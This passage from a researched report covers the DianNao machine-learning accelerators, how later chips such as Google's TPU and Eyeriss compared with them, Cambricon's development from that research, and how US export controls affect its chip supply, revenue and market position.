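Across 13 computations from the seven methods, PuDianNao was on average 21.29 times faster than an Intel Xeon processor but only 1.20 times faster than the K20M graphics card. It used 128.41 times less energy than the card, though this figure probably leaves out most or all of the energy used by PuDianNao's main memory. The speed and energy figures imply that the card drew about 107 times as much power as PuDianNao, or about 64 watts if only the chip's own 0.596 watts is counted. If main memory had taken 95% of PuDianNao's total, as it did in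 DianNao, the card would have had to draw more than 1,200 watts, far above its rating.

Support for methods other than neural networks did not become common in the wider market for accelerators. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on chips for deep and convolutional neural networks, which needed the most computation. People still used the other methods, but they had little reason to switch from a graphics card to a design that was only slightly faster, unless power was scarce.

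### What later designers kept and changed

Google had its own neural-network accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), working in data centres by 2015. On Google's own applications, it was about 15 times as fast as a contemporary Nvidia K80 GPU. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) compares the TPU with the DianNao family and notes that "no chips were fabricated" for any of the four designs. The paper also lists DianNao as having 64 multipliers, although the main published design has 256.

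The TPU divided data between on-chip and off-chip memory in almost the opposite way to DaDianNao. Its 28 MB of on-chip memory included a buffer large enough to keep neuron values out of DRAM in normal operation, but it fetched weights from DRAM at only 34 GB/s. It could work with this low bandwidth partly because it processed inputs in batches. Its 65,536 multipliers formed a systolic array, a grid in which data pass from one unit to the next. Weights stayed in the array while inputs and partial sums moved through it, whereas DianNao's NFU read new values from its buffers every cycle.

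Even so, memory bandwidth limited four of the TPU's six main applications. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that using the K80's faster type of memory would have tripled the TPU's performance and added about 10 watts to its power use. This is stronger evidence for the DianNao group's central argument than the group's own simulations, because it comes from a separate team whose chip was in daily use.

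Vivienne Sze's group at MIT, which designed the research chip Eyeriss, looked more closely at how data moves within the chip. In ShiDianNao, each partial sum stays in one processing element until it is complete, but weights and inputs keep moving. DianNao and DaDianNao keep little besides partial sums in the arithmetic units and repeatedly read the rest from larger buffers. Eyeriss gives each element a row of kernel weights and slides a row of inputs past it, so weights, inputs and partial sums all get some reuse close to the multiplier. In simulations with equal chip area and 256 processing elements, the alternatives used 1.4 to 2.5 times as much energy as this arrangement on the convolutional layers of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network. Eyeriss's designers ran the comparison and chose the network, but the result suggests that designs that had removed DRAM traffic could still save substantial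 energy by moving less data within the chip.

Other researchers tried to reduce the amount of data itself. The DianNao designs store and multiply every number, including zeros. Jouppi and colleagues describe two later designs that avoid this. Cnvlutin skips multiplications when a neuron value is zero, which happened 44% of the time, and this made it 1.4 times faster on average. The Efficient Inference Engine, from Stanford, relies on first removing about nine tenths of a network's weights. Such pruning also makes DaDianNao's approach more practical, because fewer chips can then hold the same network. Du and colleagues acknowledged that ShiDianNao could only treat removed weights as zeros, and suggested adding a decoder for compressed networks.

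Number formats also changed. The TPU used 8-bit integers for inference, and by 2020 most makers of inference chips were publishing their results in that format, according to Reuther and colleagues. 16-bit floating-point formats were becoming more common in training chips.

In 2019, the American company Cerebras presented a processor made from an entire silicon wafer. The University of Utah notes compare it to DaDianNao because both are designed to hold a whole network in on-chip memory. The wafer held 18 GB of SRAM, nine times the weight storage of 64 DaDianNao chips, and its metal layers connected the processor's parts. This avoided the slow links between separate chips that had limited DaDianNao's performance, but the processor needed 15 to 50 kilowatts.

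## How did the research become Cambricon, and what have US export controls done to it?

DianNao's control codes covered only the few types of layer its designers had planned for. In 2016, *Cambricon*, a paper by Liu, Du and colleagues, proposed a more flexible scheme based on an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. It included commands for calculating with single numbers, vectors and matrices, moving data, and controlling which command runs next. A classifier layer becomes a short program that loads the inputs and weights, multiplies the weight matrix by the input vector, applies the non-linear function and stores the result. For a new type of layer, a programmer can rearrange the same commands without changing the hardware.

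The group tested a prototype with the new instructions on ten types of neural network. The prototype, laid out for a 65-nanometre process, ran all ten, while DaDianNao could run only three. Liu and colleagues described the extra time, power and area as negligible.

This flexibility requires more software. DianNao did not use a compiler, but a chip with a general instruction set needs one, along with mathematical libraries and links to the programs that AI developers already use. Cambricon also created a programming language, BANG. By June 2026, it had put CNY 2.7 billion into its current software project, compared with CNY 3.24 billion for its data-centre chips, according to Jin Yufan (2026), in *寒武纪*. In September 2026, it joined the governing board of the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after one of the main AI software frameworks, as DIGITIMES reported in *Cambricon wins PyTorch Foundation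 board seat* (2026).

### How much of DianNao is in the products?

The same people worked on the research and the products. The 2016 paper lists Cambricon as an affiliation for six of its eight authors. All six also listed ICT, and Chen Tianshi listed another academy centre as well. The paper's first author, Liu Shaoli, was still a director and deputy general manager of Cambricon when the company published its 2025 annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026).

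That report says all of Cambricon's chips and processor designs use the company's own instruction set, MLU, and internal architecture. It counts 693 patents on the architecture and 233 on instruction sets. In slides for a university course, Chen Yunji, Li Ling and Li Wei (2020) put two early Cambricon server chips, the MLU100 and MLU270, on a timeline of deep-learning processors and traced the research back to 2007.

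None of this is detailed enough to show whether a current chip contains anything like DianNao's NFU or its three separate buffers, or whether the MLU instructions descend directly from those in the 2016 paper. Direct descent seems likely, given the people involved, but the circuits may have changed completely. DianNao worked on image networks with a few layers, while Cambricon's current chips train and run large language models.

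### From phones to data centres

Chen Tianshi and Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan, an asset-management company, registered Cambricon on 15 March 2016 with capital of CNY 900,000, according to the notes to its 2024 accounts, *财务报表附注* (2025). Cambricon first licensed processor designs to other chipmakers. In 2017, Huawei built the Cambricon 1A design into the Kirin 970 phone chip, and at one point licences brought in more than 90% of Cambricon's revenue. But in 2018 Huawei decided to use a design from its own subsidiary, HiSilicon, instead.

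Cambricon then depended on server chips, which it sells under the name Siyuan. Until 2023, most of its revenue came from computing clusters for governments and state-owned companies, according to Jin. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 20 July 2020, after an offering that raised about $369 million, but it kept losing money. It lost CNY 1.256 billion in 2022, according to Yan Cui in *寒武纪首次年度盈利 营收同比增453%*. The losses came mainly from research and development, on which Cambricon spent more than one and a half times its revenue in 2023.

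### What the Entity List rule says

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Cambricon to its Entity List, effective 16 December 2022. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) names the parent company, ten subsidiaries, and the Institute of Computing Technology, where the DianNao research took place.

BIS says it listed these and nine other organisations because they had obtained American goods, or tried to, in ways that helped China modernise its armed forces. It describes them all as major developers, makers or sellers of AI chips that are either government organisations supporting the Chinese military and defence industry or closely tied to such organisations. It does not say which items Cambricon tried to acquire, or describe any military use of its chips. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 36 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022), a law firm's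 summary, quotes Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez as saying that the additions would further restrict China's ability to use AI and advanced computing for military modernisation and human rights abuses.

Under the rule, anyone who wants to supply Cambricon with an item subject to US export regulations needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS also gave Cambricon a "footnote 4" designation, which triggers a foreign direct product rule that extends US controls to some goods made entirely outside the United States.

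The rule, which the December notice cites but does not set out, applies to foreign foundries. It covers a foreign-made item if the item, the plant that made it, or a major part of that plant is a direct product of certain US technology or software. Advanced foundries such as TSMC use American equipment, so they need a US licence to make advanced chips for Cambricon. BIS had introduced this version of the rule two months earlier, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list.

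The licence requirement also covers transfers within China, so in principle it can apply to a Chinese foundry that uses American machines. However, US officials have far less power to enforce it there.

### Foundries, design software and memory

Cambricon has never owned a factory. TSMC made its early chips, and the company says it has used processes as advanced as 7 nanometres for products including the Siyuan 290. By late 2026, SMIC, China's largest foundry, was making its chips, according to Shudushe's *寒武纪，把家底押给2027* (2026). *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026) describes SMIC's process as "7nm-class" and puts its reported yield near 20%, which means that about four in five chips on a wafer do not work.

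The Entity List very likely caused Cambricon's move from TSMC to SMIC, but this is an inference. Cambricon says only that the listing creates some risk to its supply chain and that changing suppliers costs money. However, the rule required a licence that the US government would normally refuse, and five years after the Siyuan 290's award, Cambricon was still using the same class of process while foreign rivals had moved to newer ones.

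There is less evidence about design software. The leading programs for laying out advanced chips come from American companies, so the licence requirement should cover them, but Cambricon has kept developing new chips since 2022. In discussing supply risks, its annual report mentions licensed circuit designs, servers, foundries and packaging firms, but not design software. The company could be using older licences, Chinese programs or both, and the effect on its designs is unclear.

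Memory is a more visible problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM mounted next to the processor, because ordinary DRAM delivers weights too slowly, as it did for DianNao. In December 2024, BIS restricted HBM exports to China. Shudushe says the Chinese memory maker CXMT began trial production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, in 2026, and that Cambricon was testing it for products that could appear in 2027 at the earliest.

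Brokers quoted in CFi's *寒武纪备货激增叠加国产算力替代加速* (2026) say Cambricon is stockpiling materials because HBM and foundry capacity are scarce. Export controls only partly explain the HBM shortage. The same brokers expected nine large cloud companies worldwide to double their capital spending to $957 billion in 2026, and much of that pays for servers that also need HBM.

### Growth, customers and stock

Cambricon made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2024 and its first annual profit in 2025. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) reports revenue of about $1.4 billion over nine months of 2026.

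| Period | Revenue (CNY billion) | Net profit or loss (CNY billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.709 | −0.848 |
| 2024 | 1.174 | −0.452 |
| 2025 | 6.497 | 2.059 |
| January–September 2026 | 9.526 | 3.715 |

In 2025, Cambricon sold 117,436 chips and accelerator cards, three times as many as the year before, and earned over 80% more revenue from each one. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products) fell from 56.7% to 55.2%, so the cost of each unit must have risen about as fast as its price. Government grants of CNY 263 million added to Cambricon's profit, which would have been large without them.

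A few customers buy most of the chips. The top five accounted for 94.63% of revenue in 2024 and 88.66% in 2025, when four of them were new. Peddie reports that a single client, which Chinese media identify as ByteDance, provided roughly 80% of revenue in the first half of 2025. That share would be about CNY 2.3 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the audited accounts, where the largest customer bought only CNY 1.7 billion in all of 2025, or 26% of that year's revenue. Both figures could be right only if ByteDance bought many of its chips through other companies, such as server makers.

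Cambricon also depends heavily on one supplier, which it does not name and which received 55% of its purchasing budget in 2025.

Cambricon's inventories reached CNY 11.665 billion at the end of September 2026, more than its revenue for the year so far. At its recent gross margin, that stock would cover about two years of sales at the current pace. At the end of June, raw materials and goods at outside processors made up 93% of inventories and finished products only about 1%, so most of the September total is probably not unsold chips. Chen Tianshi declined to give an updated breakdown when investors asked, according to Shudushe.

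Cambricon is betting that the materials it has stockpiled will stay useful and that demand will keep growing. By the end of September, customers had paid only CNY 141 million in advance, while Cambricon owed suppliers nearly CNY 5 billion on notes, up from CNY 351 million at the end of 2025, according to the *China Securities Journal*'s *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). The company has already written down the value of some materials as they aged. Its operations used more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, despite a record profit.

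Cambricon aims for total revenue of at least CNY 100 billion from 2026 to 2028. The target is part of a staff share plan, according to CFi's *寒武纪毛利率提升存货过百亿 订单能见度高进入收获期* (2026), so it is a condition for rewards, not a forecast. Brokers expected revenue of about CNY 15.5 billion in 2026. To meet the target from that level, revenue would have to grow by about 89% in each of the next two years, reaching about CNY 55 billion in 2028.

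### Do the controls limit Cambricon or protect it?

Supporters argue that the controls limit the number and quality of chips China can make. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, then head of BIS, told a congressional committee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm IDC later put Huawei's deliveries at about 812,000, according to Peddie. The two figures may not count the same products, but the gap suggests that US officials underestimated Chinese supply.

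Critics argue that the controls give Chinese companies a protected market in which to improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but others have described the same effect on Cambricon. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Chipmaker Cambricon's Breakneck Growth Starts to Slow* (2026) says Washington created a significant opening for Chinese suppliers in April 2025, when it began requiring licences to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

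Cambricon's growth began before the H20 rule. It became profitable at the end of 2024, and in the first three months of 2025 its revenue was CNY 1.11 billion, almost as much as in all of 2024. The H20 rule may have helped revenue rise to CNY 1.77 billion in the next quarter. Earlier controls could also have contributed, because they had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022.

Beijing has also been pushing Chinese buyers toward local chips. In September 2024, Cambricon's shares rose by the daily limit of 20% after reports that the Chinese government was pressing companies to replace Nvidia's processors with local ones. By the spring of 2026, the government's list of approved AI hardware for procurement included Cambricon and Huawei but not Nvidia, according to Peddie. Cambricon's accounts can't show how many orders came from US controls and how many from Chinese pressure. Even if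 Washington lifted its controls, Beijing could keep much of the Chinese market closed to Nvidia.

Cambricon's market is certainly sheltered. The company earned just CNY 67,000 outside mainland China in 2025, about one hundred-thousandth of its revenue. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it could compete with Nvidia where customers can choose freely. Peddie puts Chinese processors several generations behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips in raw performance.

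There is also good evidence of a limit on how many chips Cambricon can supply. After jumping in the second quarter of 2025, its revenue stayed between CNY 1.7 billion and CNY 1.9 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. Industry estimates cited by Shudushe suggest that in 2026 SMIC could make about 2.6 million AI chips on the process Cambricon uses, against Chinese demand for 4.2 million. Cambricon's estimated share of that capacity is about 11%, or 286,000 chips.

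An estimate from revenue is similar. If Cambricon earned as much per unit in 2026 as in 2025, the brokers' forecast of CNY 15.5 billion would mean about 281,000 units. Peddie reports a target of 500,000, which looks out of reach on either estimate. Both estimates are rough, since the source of the capacity figures is unclear and prices have probably changed. Shudushe cites a Reuters report that Cambricon had raised its quotes for its next chip, the 690, by 20% to 30% in two months. Cambricon responded that it had not announced any price increase.

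Even so, 281,000 units would be more than twice the 2025 total, so the controls have not stopped production from growing. They seem to have made chips scarce and removed the strongest foreign competitor, which allows a company with access to SMIC to sell almost everything it can make. The shortage still hurts companies that need the chips. In December 2026, Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on its new model, M4 (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

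Keeping Nvidia out also doesn't protect Cambricon from Chinese rivals. Cambricon supplied about 7% of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese companies delivered in 2025, or about 3% of the whole Chinese market. Morningstar's *Cambricon Technologies Corp Ltd Class A Analysis*, dated 3 December 2026, ranks it third among Chinese designers by volume, behind Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head. Morningstar expects Cambricon's market share to peak at 17% by 2027, then fall as Huawei and the large internet companies' own chips gain ground. It forecasts that Cambricon's revenue will grow by an average of 89% a year to 2028. If that is a compound rate from 2025, revenue in 2028 would be about CNY 44 billion, a fifth below what Cambricon would probably need that year to reach its target.
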